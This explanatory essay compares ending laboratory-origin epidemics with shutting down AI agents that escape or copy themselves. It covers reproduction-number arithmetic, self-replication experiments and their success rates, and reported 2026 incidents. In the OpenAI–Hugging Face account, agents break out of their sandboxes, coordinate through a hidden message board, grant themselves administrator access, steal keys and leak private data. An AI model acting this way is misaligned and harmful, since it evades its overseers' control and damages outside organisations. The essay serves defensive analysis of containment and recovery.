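# Recovering after an escape: ending epidemics compared with shutting down copied AI systems

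## What recovery from an escape means

A pathogen is a virus, bacterium or other organism that causes disease. Laboratories keep pathogens to study them, to test for them and to make vaccines, and sometimes one escapes. AI systems can also escape from their developers. A modern AI model is a file of numbers called weights. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to operate a computer, and it can run commands, write software and log in to other machines. During 2026, agents using models from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

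In both fields, something escapes when it gets beyond the place or controls meant to contain it. An escaped virus can multiply because every person it infects makes more of it, whereas a chlorine leak thins out as it drifts. An AI system able to set up more running copies of itself could multiply in much the same way as a virus. Recoverability is how far people can undo such an escape, and it depends heavily on what escaped.

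### Pathogens outside the laboratory

Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, list 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024. People in the community fell ill in 56 of them, and somebody died in 29. A leak is much more likely to be listed if outsiders fall ill, so these shares probably overstate how often leaks do harm. Harm was rarer among accidents reported regardless of outcome. US authorities received 639 release reports from 2004 to 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved an infection caught in the laboratory, and none of these led to a death or a second case. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a count of 309 incidents from 2000 to 2021, which includes both infections of laboratory staff and escapes. Procedural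 errors were responsible for 69.3% of them.

Most accidents have no serious consequences, and the few that do differ greatly. At a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and no one replaced it. The machines ran for several hours, and anthrax spores drifted over a ceramics plant and a nearby town. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, though the true figures are unknown. Anthrax almost never passes from one person to another, so doctors had no chain of infection to break. By contrast, the influenza that appeared in northeast China in May 1977 spread worldwide. It was H1N1, a type that had disappeared from humans some twenty years before, and its genes closely matched strains from 1949 and 1950. Dhawan and colleagues conclude that a laboratory had kept the virus since then and released it by accident, possibly during work on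 a vaccine.

### Why compare the two at all

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States. His written *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) explains that they have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and may cause global epidemics. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the secret order recording the decision, kept chemical weapons for retaliation and ruled out only their first use. Nixon never said that he treated the two differently because biological agents reproduce, but his warning about epidemics suggests it. He also kept the research that would help after an outbreak. The statement allowed defensive work such as immunization, and in his spoken *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and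 Programs* (1969) Nixon added measures for "controlling and preventing the spread of disease". The memorandum even permitted research into offensive methods, but only as much as was needed to understand the threats that defenses had to meet.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that AI is more like nuclear, chemical and biological technologies than like electricity or the printing press, and that a state which loses control of its AI endangers every other state. Most of their detailed comparisons are nuclear. They treat AI chips somewhat like uranium, and they model deterrence between AI powers on mutual assured destruction. Their biological example is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which they offer as a model for how AI companies could detect misuse. Nearly all of these measures are meant to work before an escape. Gruetzemacher (2026), in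 *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, criticizes writing on AI risk in general for the same gap, with plenty on prevention but very little on what to do once a system is already operating outside human control. Medicine has a long record of responding to epidemics already under way, which is the best reason to compare them with AI escapes.

### What it means for an AI to be out

In all the incidents of 2026, an AI acted on outside machines while its weights stayed with the developer. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, summarises an example from Anthropic's review of 141,006 of its own test runs. The model Claude Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise that the testers had described as offline but that was connected to the internet. It came across setup instructions for a software package that did not exist,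 registered an account on the public package index, and published a package of its own. That package stayed up for roughly an hour and ran on fifteen computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test. Another of these incidents was the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The institute puts them at Level 2 on a scale where Level 5 means a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms.

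An AI in this position can do a lot of harm, but the developer can stop the model because it has not left the developer's systems. Anything the agent made or took, such as the package, the account or a stolen password, remains afterwards.

A copied agent program that still calls a hosted model is a different problem, because it depends on a provider's servers. The program itself is small and easy to copy, but it sends each question to a model on those servers and acts on the answer. To do so it needs an API key, which works like a password and identifies the account to charge. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) names stolen API keys as one way misaligned agents could start more agents. Even if such copies were running on thousands of machines in dozens of countries, the provider could cut them all off, as long as it could tell their requests from those of ordinary customers.

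Copies that carry the model's weights can run on other machines, so the developer can no longer stop them by switching off its own servers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication in this stronger sense, as an agent putting its model weights, its application code and the software needed to run them onto other machines without human supervision. Crawley and Tanaka describe two ways this could happen. An agent could secretly copy out its own weights, or it could break into somebody's hardware and install an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. In the second case, the original AI's weights stay where they were, and the new copies run on a different model. Because that model was already public, nobody can realistically expect to erase every copy of it.

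Who starts the copying also matters. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), which reports experiments on such copying, distinguishes agents that people release on purpose from agents that replicate on their own initiative. A person who released an agent on purpose probably still has its files and can release it again.

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) provides terms that help to classify the news reports. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, as criminals and computer worms have done for decades. Breaking out means leaving the environment meant to contain the AI. According to Sourbut, both had already happened by October 2026, while full escape and the infiltration of organisations by an AI insider were still hypothetical. An AI that only acts on outside systems can break out and break in, and so escape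 its controls, without making a full escape.

In a real emergency, responders may not know at first which of these they are dealing with. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a smarter-than-human AI would hide its plans, and that its code could already be running elsewhere by the time its operators noticed an escape attempt. Such an AI would be far more capable than those in the 2026 incidents, but operators can be slow to notice what less capable systems do, too. The earliest run that Anthropic found dated from April, and the company found it only when it reviewed its records in July.

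### Stopped, removed, and not coming back

An escape can be over in three senses, and reaching one does not guarantee the next. The first is that spread has stopped, so the number of infections or copies is falling. The second is that every case or copy is gone. The third is that nothing is left anywhere that could restart the spread.

Epidemiologists make similar distinctions. *Towards the endgame and beyond* defines control as bringing a disease down to a locally acceptable level, elimination as zero new infections in a defined area, and eradication as a permanent worldwide zero "with no more risk of reintroduction". Control requires continued work, and elimination may too. *How absolute is zero?*, in its history of malaria campaigns, quotes a 1982 conference report that described elimination as "reversible by importation of infection from other areas".

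The return of H1N1 influenza in 1977 is a strong reason to treat the possibility of return as a separate test of recovery. Nobody had caught or carried the virus for about twenty years, but it had survived in a reservoir, a place where a pathogen persists unseen and from which it can come back. In this case the reservoir was very probably a laboratory freezer. A strain of *Salmonella* called ATCC 14028s is an even clearer example. Several commercial suppliers and many laboratories hold stocks of it, and *Genomic population structure associated with repeated escape of Salmonella enterica ATCC14028s* infers from the genes of bacteria found in rivers, fruit and vegetables that it has escaped multiple times. With stocks in so many collections, the strain is close to a microbial equivalent of an open-weight AI model, and cleaning one river would not prevent another escape.

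Shutting down an AI system stops a running copy, but the machine may still hold everything needed to restart it. Deleting the weights prevents anyone from starting that copy again. An organisation with poor records may also not know which agents are still running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a possible "shadow population" of agents that an organisation believes it has retired but that keep running, using resources and acting in its name with nobody in charge of them.

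Gruetzemacher's emergency plan allows for this gap. Containment comes first, and it requires only that the AI can no longer operate freely, even if it survives. The next step, which Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralization, has to finish before anyone reconnects the networks, because reconnecting them could let a dormant copy on a forgotten device start up again. The order seems right, but it makes the period before reconnection disruptive, since hospitals, banks and everyone else may have to live with the disconnection until searchers are satisfied. How hard recovery would be depends partly on how loss of control is defined. Gruetzemacher uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which a loss-of-control scenario is one where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2026 break-ins hardly qualify by that standard, since the developers could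 still turn their models off.

Repairing the damage is a further job, though people often use "recovery" for it and the other jobs alike. Gruetzemacher uses the word for restoring power, supply chains and government after the incident and after the drastic measures taken against it. The harm can be permanent even when the escape is over. In April 1955 Cutter Laboratories in California shipped polio vaccine that still contained live virus. The authorities withdrew it on 27 April, and cases fell sharply by June. By then, as Dhawan and colleagues recount, 164 people had severe paralysis and 10 had died. Likewise, deleting an AI that has copied a hospital's records to a public website does not make the records private again.

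### The reproduction number

Whether spread is stopping comes down to two rates. Let b be the number of new infections or copies that each existing one causes per day. Let g be the share of existing ones removed per day, which for patients means recovery, isolation or death, and for AI copies means shutdown, disconnection or deletion. If there are N of them today, the number changes by (b − g)N per day. Each one lasts 1/g days on average and causes b new ones on each of those days, so over its whole life it causes

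R = b/g

new ones. This is the reproduction number. When R is above 1, each case more than replaces itself and the total grows. When R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last and the spread dies away, even though some new infections still occur.

Suppose b is 0.3 and g is 0.1. An infected person then stays infectious for ten days on average, R is 3, and the number of infections doubles about every three and a half days (the doubling time). If doctors find and isolate patients faster, so that g rises to 0.4, R drops to 0.75, and a thousand cases take 69 days to shrink to about one. If people also cut their contacts, so that b falls to 0.2, R is 0.5 and the same decline takes 35 days. *Towards the endgame and beyond* gives the same rule of thumb: elimination takes twice as long when R is 0.75 as when it is 0.5. Elimination therefore takes a very long time if R is only just below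 1.

R does not measure speed. If b were 3 and g were 1, R would again be 3, but the doubling time would be a little over eight hours. Software can plausibly copy itself that fast, so a response that would be prompt for an epidemic could come far too late.

Epidemiologists use two versions of the reproduction number. The basic reproduction number, R₀, assumes that no one is immune. The effective reproduction number accounts for people who are already immune. If a share p of the population is immune, it equals R₀(1 − p). A machine without the security hole that an AI uses to get in is like an immune person.

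Crawley and Tanaka arrive at the same ratio for AI agents. In their simplest model, each agent makes one attempt per time interval to set up more agents. The attempt succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of existing agents is lost each interval. R is κq/μ. If a success adds two agents and defenders remove a tenth of the population per interval, the population grows when more than one in twenty attempts succeeds. They present this as a toy theory, not a forecast, and it assumes that agents never run out of machines to take over.

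They count only active systems that can help to add more, so N excludes a file of weights sitting on a disk. That is reasonable for predicting growth, but it would be a mistake to judge whether an escape is over this way, because R and N can both be zero while the file still exists.

Crawley and Tanaka also consider agents that work together. Their chance of success then rises with their number, so R increases as the population grows. A group that would die out when small can therefore grow if it starts out large. In epidemics, R usually falls as infections accumulate, because people who have recovered are often immune, which leaves fewer people to infect.

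## How AI copies spread across computers, and what limits them

How quickly AI copies multiply depends on how soon each one can get another running. A copy that runs its own weights needs a machine it can control with enough memory to hold the model, the weights themselves, software to run them, and enough time to finish setting up before anybody notices. Influenza can infect almost anyone who lacks immunity, but most of the world's computers couldn't run a capable AI model even if nobody defended them.

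### What a copy needs

Memory is the hardest requirement to get around. A model's weights are numbers called parameters, and a model with more parameters needs more memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 27 gigabytes (GB), plus some working space. Engineers can store each parameter in half a byte, which halves the file size but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

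AI models vary enormously in size. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a model with one billion parameters on a cheap single-board computer at home. The 768 MB file fitted easily in the computer's 4 GB of memory, but the model performed poorly. Given a list of three devices it was allowed to control, it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some leading models may have more than five trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model that size would take up 5,000 GB, so one copy would need more than sixty of the 80 GB graphics processors common in data centres.

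A copy can get the weights from the machine it already runs on or, if they belong to an open-weight model, from a public download site. The software that runs them is free, but getting it to work on an unfamiliar machine takes some skill, and many of the attempts in the experiments below failed at that stage. A copy also needs enough time. If it takes an hour to set up a successor and defenders remove copies after ten minutes on average, it will rarely succeed.

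A copy that uses a hosted model avoids nearly all of this, because the model runs on the provider's servers. It could therefore spread faster and to far more machines, but only while its API keys work. An AI that only acts on outside systems makes no copies, so it has no growth rate.

### Copying from server to server

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, combined the steps in experiments reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In the basic set-up, one machine ran an AI agent and a second ran a website with a weakness the researchers had planted. They gave the agent written instructions to take over the second machine and set up a working copy of a model on it, then provided no further help. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

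The researchers tested agents running several versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and these agents copied their own weights. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of Claude and GPT on their own servers, so agents running those models could not copy their own weights and installed the largest of the Qwen models instead. The number before the B in a Qwen model's name is its parameter count in billions.

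| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 | 16% |
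| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which makes a big difference for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of runs overall. I wouldn't count on refusals as a barrier, though.

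Whether the models refused depended heavily on how the researchers worded the request, and anyone with the weights of an open-weight model can retrain it not to refuse.

Over the nine months from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, almost all the improvement came after the break-in, in moving and installing the very large file of model weights. Breaking in was easy from the start because the targets were easy. Opus 4 took control of the target machine in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and had a working model at the end of 2. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 runs, transferred the weights in all of them, and had a working model at the end of 29.

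The 81% also applies to only one step. The copy that Opus 4.6 leaves behind is a Qwen model, so it would have to make the next copy with Qwen's abilities. Cutting off the original agent's access to Claude would not stop this copy.

Palisade also tested longer chains. In one, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and copied itself to a machine in the United States, from there to one in Finland, and from there to one in India. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The agent received one instruction at the start, and each copy passed it on to the next. The researchers stopped the chain after the third copy, which could still have continued.

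This chain shows that such spread is possible, but not how often it would work. For Qwen3.5-122B, the researchers measured each step separately, starting each time from a copy that had already succeeded. The success rate was 19% for the first step, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. Multiplying these rates gives about a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing all three steps with one try at each.

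A real agent could try again after failing, however. If each attempt took an hour and succeeded 6% of the time, an agent that never stopped trying would make about 1.4 new copies a day. If the copies did the same, the population would double roughly every twelve hours. That calculation assumes an endless supply of machines as weak as the test servers, which doesn't exist. Palisade's agents also didn't have to look for a target, since the instruction named it. The paper suggests that the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have suitable graphics processors and defences weak enough for current open-weight models to breach.

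### Using weaker machines

The shortage of suitable servers matters less if one powerful machine can serve many weak ones. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that works this way. When it captured a machine with a good graphics processor, it installed an open-weight model there. On weaker machines it installed only the agent program, which sent queries to the model on one of the more powerful captured machines.

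The researchers released the worm 15 times, for a week each time, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average it copied itself to 20.4 of them, and its longest line of descent reached seven generations. Growing from one machine to about twenty in a week means doubling about every 1.6 days. Growth probably slowed as the worm ran out of targets, so the doubling time may have been shorter at first.

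The copies on the weaker machines resemble hosted-model copies, except that they rely on a stolen machine rather than a company that can close an account. Cleaning that machine would cut off every copy that relied on it, unless those copies could switch to another. Guan and colleagues argue that, with the model running in several places, removing any single machine would not stop the worm.

Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether copies could run without powerful machines. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they had a model with nine billion parameters try to get an AI model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. They also split Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory, too little to hold the model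 alone.

The split model worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, so the model wrote one word every three or four seconds. If setting up a new copy took 50,000 tokens of output (an illustrative figure), the boxes would need a day and a half to produce them. The new copy would then need another fifteen boxes. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a replicator on such devices would have a doubling time of days. That seems reasonable given these speeds, but nobody has measured it in a replicator that was actually spreading.

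They tested the whole process on eight cloud machines behind a firewall, each imitating an Android device. They planted a worm on one machine and instructed it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. With GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the process.

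GLM-5.2 has about 744 billion parameters, nearly thirty times as many as the model on the TV boxes. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) points out that it ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread, even with small models already running on the devices. The experiment therefore does not show that a copy carrying its own weights can reproduce on household hardware.

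Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps, but they made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate, though they call this a rough estimate. As of early December 2026, the forecast period had a few weeks left. A small model that matches GLM-5.2 on this test will still have done so under the same simplified conditions.

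Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Copies might therefore get better at spreading over successive generations without anyone improving the model itself.

### How well the objections hold up

Critics responded to Anthropic's study within a day or so. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, complained that Anthropic's own testing software had launched the agents, that the agents had been instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote. The Dispute Index lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo, a journalist at *The Register*.

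Zhou and Freeman concede much of this. They describe their success rate as an upper bound because of the missing login, and Saxton quotes them as admitting, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." The main disagreement is over whether such experiments justify a warning that small replicators may be months away.

The complaint about the instructions seems to me the weaker one.

Because the models were instructed to spread, the test doesn't show whether they would do so unasked. But a criminal releasing a worm would give it this kind of instruction, so the test was realistic in that respect for deliberate releases.

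The weakness of the targets is a much more serious problem in all three sets of experiments. Palisade's servers had one simple flaw each and none of the firewalls or intrusion detection that a company would normally have. Guan and colleagues planted weaknesses throughout their network. In Anthropic's test, the researchers had removed some security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). The TV box results show only that cheap hardware can run a model, not that an AI could get onto it. Still, a worm doesn't need to break into well-defended machines if it finds enough poorly defended ones, and many cheap household devices are insecure. How many of them a worm could reach is the biggest unknown in any estimate of its growth, and it depends partly on patching.

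File size slows the spread of large models more than that of small ones. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 119 GB. A company connection of one gigabit a second could move them in 16 minutes, but a home connection uploading at 20 megabits a second would take 13 hours. A model with 26 billion parameters, at half a byte each, would take about an hour and a half over the same home connection, and Saxton's model about five minutes. These smaller models' transfer times are very short compared with a doubling time of days.

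But models that fit in small files are less capable. In October 2026, the models small enough for cheap devices could not yet complete the whole process, and the model that could was far too big for them. The forecast for the end of the year amounts to predicting that this gap will close.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, notes that some self-replicating systems might spread widely yet be far from able to cause large-scale harm. It also argues that a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a single cluster of computers that no authority monitors. Such a model could do its damage from there without spreading to thousands of machines.

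Palisade's paper lists several signs that could give away a copying agent, including large file transfers, unusual activity on graphics processors and scanning of the network. Large transfers and busy processors are routine at a company that works with AI, so they might not attract attention there. They would look very odd in an accountant's office, but only if someone was monitoring the systems. Hardly anyone monitors the traffic of a TV box, so the risk of detection limits copying least on the small devices in Anthropic's study.

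The experiments also don't show that a worm could stay hidden from people searching for it. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have concealed theirs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls their result "stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation", and adds that isolating machines, cancelling stolen credentials and patching would still break the worm's paths. The difficulty is acting quickly enough. Companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a figure cited in the paper, while Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes per copy.

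### How fast removal has to be

A worked example illustrates how quickly defenders would have to remove copies that spread at these speeds. All of its inputs are assumptions. Suppose that 10,000 copies are running and that their number would double every three days if none were removed, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of "days". Suppose also that suitable machines never run out and that defenders remove the same share of copies each day.

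Doubling every three days means growing at a rate of

b = ln 2 / 3 ≈ 0.231 a day.

Defenders therefore have to remove copies at a rate above 0.231 a day for the number to fall. If they manage g = 0.30, the number shrinks at 0.30 − 0.231 = 0.069 a day, and the time for 10,000 copies to fall to one is

ln(10,000) / 0.069 ≈ 134 days.

| Removal rate per day | Average life of a copy | R | What happens to 10,000 copies |
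|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 days | 2.3 | They double about every 5 days |
| 0.231 | 4.3 days | 1 | Their number stays level |
| 0.30 | 3.3 days | 0.77 | They fall to one in about 134 days |
| 0.60 | 1.7 days | 0.39 | They fall to one in about 25 days |

Doubling the removal rate from 0.30 to 0.60 makes the number of copies fall more than five times as fast, since all of the extra removal adds to the decline. But if copies survived for ten days on average, about as long as a typical intrusion goes undetected, their number would grow every day.

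If copies doubled every hour, which is roughly the pace Palisade's chain would reach if every attempt worked, defenders would have to remove each copy within 87 minutes on average just to keep the number level. People working by hand couldn't do that across thousands of machines in different countries, but they would have a chance if copies doubled every three days.

The 134 days are an average, and about one copy is still expected to remain after that time. At the same rates, defenders would need another 67 days to bring the expected number of copies down to 0.01.

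The assumption most likely to mislead is that defenders remove every kind of copy equally fast. Suppose 9,900 copies are on company servers, where the removal rate is 0.30, and 100 are on household devices, where it is 0.10. Suppose also that each group spreads only to machines of its own kind. The total would fall for about twenty days, to just under 4,000, and the defenders would seem to be winning. It would then rise again to above 6,000 by day 30, with four out of five copies on household devices.

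## Shutting down an AI whose developer still holds its weights

Defenders have to remove copies machine by machine only if the copies can run without their developer. If every copy relies on a model on the developer's servers, the developer can stop them all by shutting down that model. Without the model's replies, an agent can do nothing further, no matter how many machines it has broken into or whether anyone has found them.

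Shutting down a hosted model is like curing every patient in the world at the same moment, without having to find them. It reduces R to zero. Medicine has no equivalent, because each infected person carries everything the virus needs to reproduce. Health workers have to find patients, or protect the people around them, one at a time. Cutting off the source only prevents future exposures. After Cutter's polio vaccine came off the market, for example, children who had already received it could still fall ill.

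A shutdown by the developer is complete only if the AI never made copies. Copies that rely on the developer's hosted model could survive it if somebody had set them up to switch to another company's model. Copies that carry their own weights would keep running, and even a few could undo the benefit. Suppose a shutdown stops 999 of every 1,000 copies, and the rest carry their own weights and double in number every three days. Ten doublings would multiply them by 1,024, returning the total to its original level in a month.

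### What a full shutdown involves

The developer's first step is to stop the runs, and it can stop a single run, every run of one kind of test, or the whole model. A narrow stop disrupts less work but can miss a run that nobody has linked to the incident. Businesses that use AI agents face the same choice. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. Axios also points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they cannot be turned off at a single point. A developer can still turn off all of those computers, but it has to know where every version of the model is running.

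Then somebody has to cancel the credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that the agents collected or created. These keep working for anyone who holds them, even after the agents stop. In the Hugging Face incident, agents obtained some access tokens that were valid for a year. They also stole a signing key, which a server uses to mark access tokens as genuine. Anyone with that key can make new administrator tokens, so cancelling the existing ones won't keep them out until somebody also replaces the key.

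Stopping the runs also leaves the weights in storage, where an employee who hasn't heard about the incident could start the model again. OpenAI dealt with this by moving the saved versions of its model to restricted storage, removing the copies from their original locations and starting to change the keys that protected them. It did not delete the model. Keeping the weights allows researchers to study what went wrong, but someone could use them to restart the model, just as virus samples kept in a laboratory freezer could start another outbreak. Safety then depends on who has access to them.

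Cleaning the outside systems is the slowest part, because the developer usually has no right to enter them. Their owners have to do it, and they need to know what to look for. Some of what agents leave behind can run without an AI model. OpenAI describes a small script that its agents installed on Hugging Face's servers. The script checked a public dataset every five seconds for new commands and ran them. Turning off the model would have stopped the agents from writing commands, but the script would have kept checking until somebody removed it.

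### The Hugging Face incident

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the agents worked on isolated virtual computers without internet access, but they could install software from an internal package store called Artifactory. In May they began leaving notes for one another in the store, and on 26 May they used it to reach the internet, which OpenAI had not intended.

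OpenAI had several chances to stop them before it did.

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued into June |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
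| 5 July | The package store had crashed, and agents had given themselves administrator access to it | Staff took the store offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

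The response of 5 July is the most instructive because it worked briefly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that rebuilding the store wiped the message board as a side effect. Staff also revoked the agents' credentials and blocked one of the routes they had used. But agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

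OpenAI had trained the model behind most of this activity during the weeks when the first board and the internet access existed. Its staff had cleaned the store, but the model probably still had the habits it had learned there. The weights acted as a reservoir, like a patient who still carries an infection after the contaminated well has been cleaned.

The escape then grew quickly, though no agent copied itself. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and some found the board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, nonprofits that study AI risk.

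More agents joined the board after OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. In epidemic terms, this was like sending susceptible people into a place where an infection was spreading. OpenAI could have ended the growth by launching no more agents, even before it understood what they were doing.

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last action by an agent came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Many of the runs had ended the day before, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. OpenAI discovered its agents' role a week after the breach, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Meanwhile, other agents worked their way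 into OpenAI's internal network.

The alert that led to a shutdown came 54 days after the first unintended internet access, in May. However, the May activity came from separate research work, and OpenAI has found no evidence linking it to the break-in that Hugging Face disclosed. Measured from the return of internet access on 8 July, the delay was eleven and a half days, close to the median time companies take to detect an intrusion.

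The agents depended on models that OpenAI was running, so it could have stopped them on any of those 54 days. It paused its hacking tests in early July and then restarted them, but it did not recognize that this was an escape. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, although another team had seen signs of both problems in May. The hacking may also have been easy to dismiss because the agents had been assigned to hack. OpenAI accepts that some early signs "should have triggered an earlier response".

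METR's broader *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also suggests that stopping was feasible. It found that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but could not make them highly robust against efforts to stop them. METR expected deployments that robust to become more plausible within months.

### From the first stop to the last checkpoint

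The alert on 19 July arrived at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of a machine that the package store ran on. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. OpenAI's shutdown still went ahead, but the hours between an alert and a shutdown can make the shutdown harder, because an intruder with the monitoring tool's credentials might try to keep the tool from detecting activity.

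During the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used for messages. They then blocked ExploitGym from running at all. They found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account. When OpenAI warned Hugging Face, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same break-in. If OpenAI had deleted everything in the storage account, the companies might have taken longer to make the connection.

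By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked its weights. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model at issue and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

Ten days passed between the first stop and the last checkpoint that OpenAI has reported, even though the company owned every machine involved. A developer can stop every instance at once only if its records are complete. Ten days is still shorter than the months it can take to end an epidemic, and the search was confined to one company.

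The shutdown didn't disrupt OpenAI's customers. Only a few employees used the main research model, and it was easy to do without. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also a commercial product. OpenAI was able to stop the tests using it and leave the product running because it knew which runs were responsible. If a dangerous agent had been operating undetected among the sessions of millions of paying users, the company might have had to choose between leaving it running and cutting everyone off.

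Outsiders have confirmed only part of this history. Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' behaviour mainly from 7 to 13 July, and their remit did not include OpenAI's own investigation and clean-up, so the dates of the shutdown come from OpenAI.

### What the shutdown could not undo

The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and taken private datasets. OpenAI could delete the copies on its own machines, such as a private 731-megabyte file of hacking-test material. It had less control over data that the agents had posted elsewhere. One group of runs encrypted a 16-megabyte private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Other agents posted private data publicly without encrypting it. The hosts can take such files down, but anybody who downloaded them before then still has them.

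Stolen credentials are easier to deal with, because their owner can make them worthless by replacing them. But there were many to replace, and one forgotten key could let an intruder back in. Agents had collected passwords and keys for Hugging Face's databases, cloud services, code repositories and internal messaging, along with dozens of keys for other companies' services.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. Tampering could have made the damage much worse, because people download those files and use them on their own machines, where a tampered file could have kept causing harm long after OpenAI had turned its models off.

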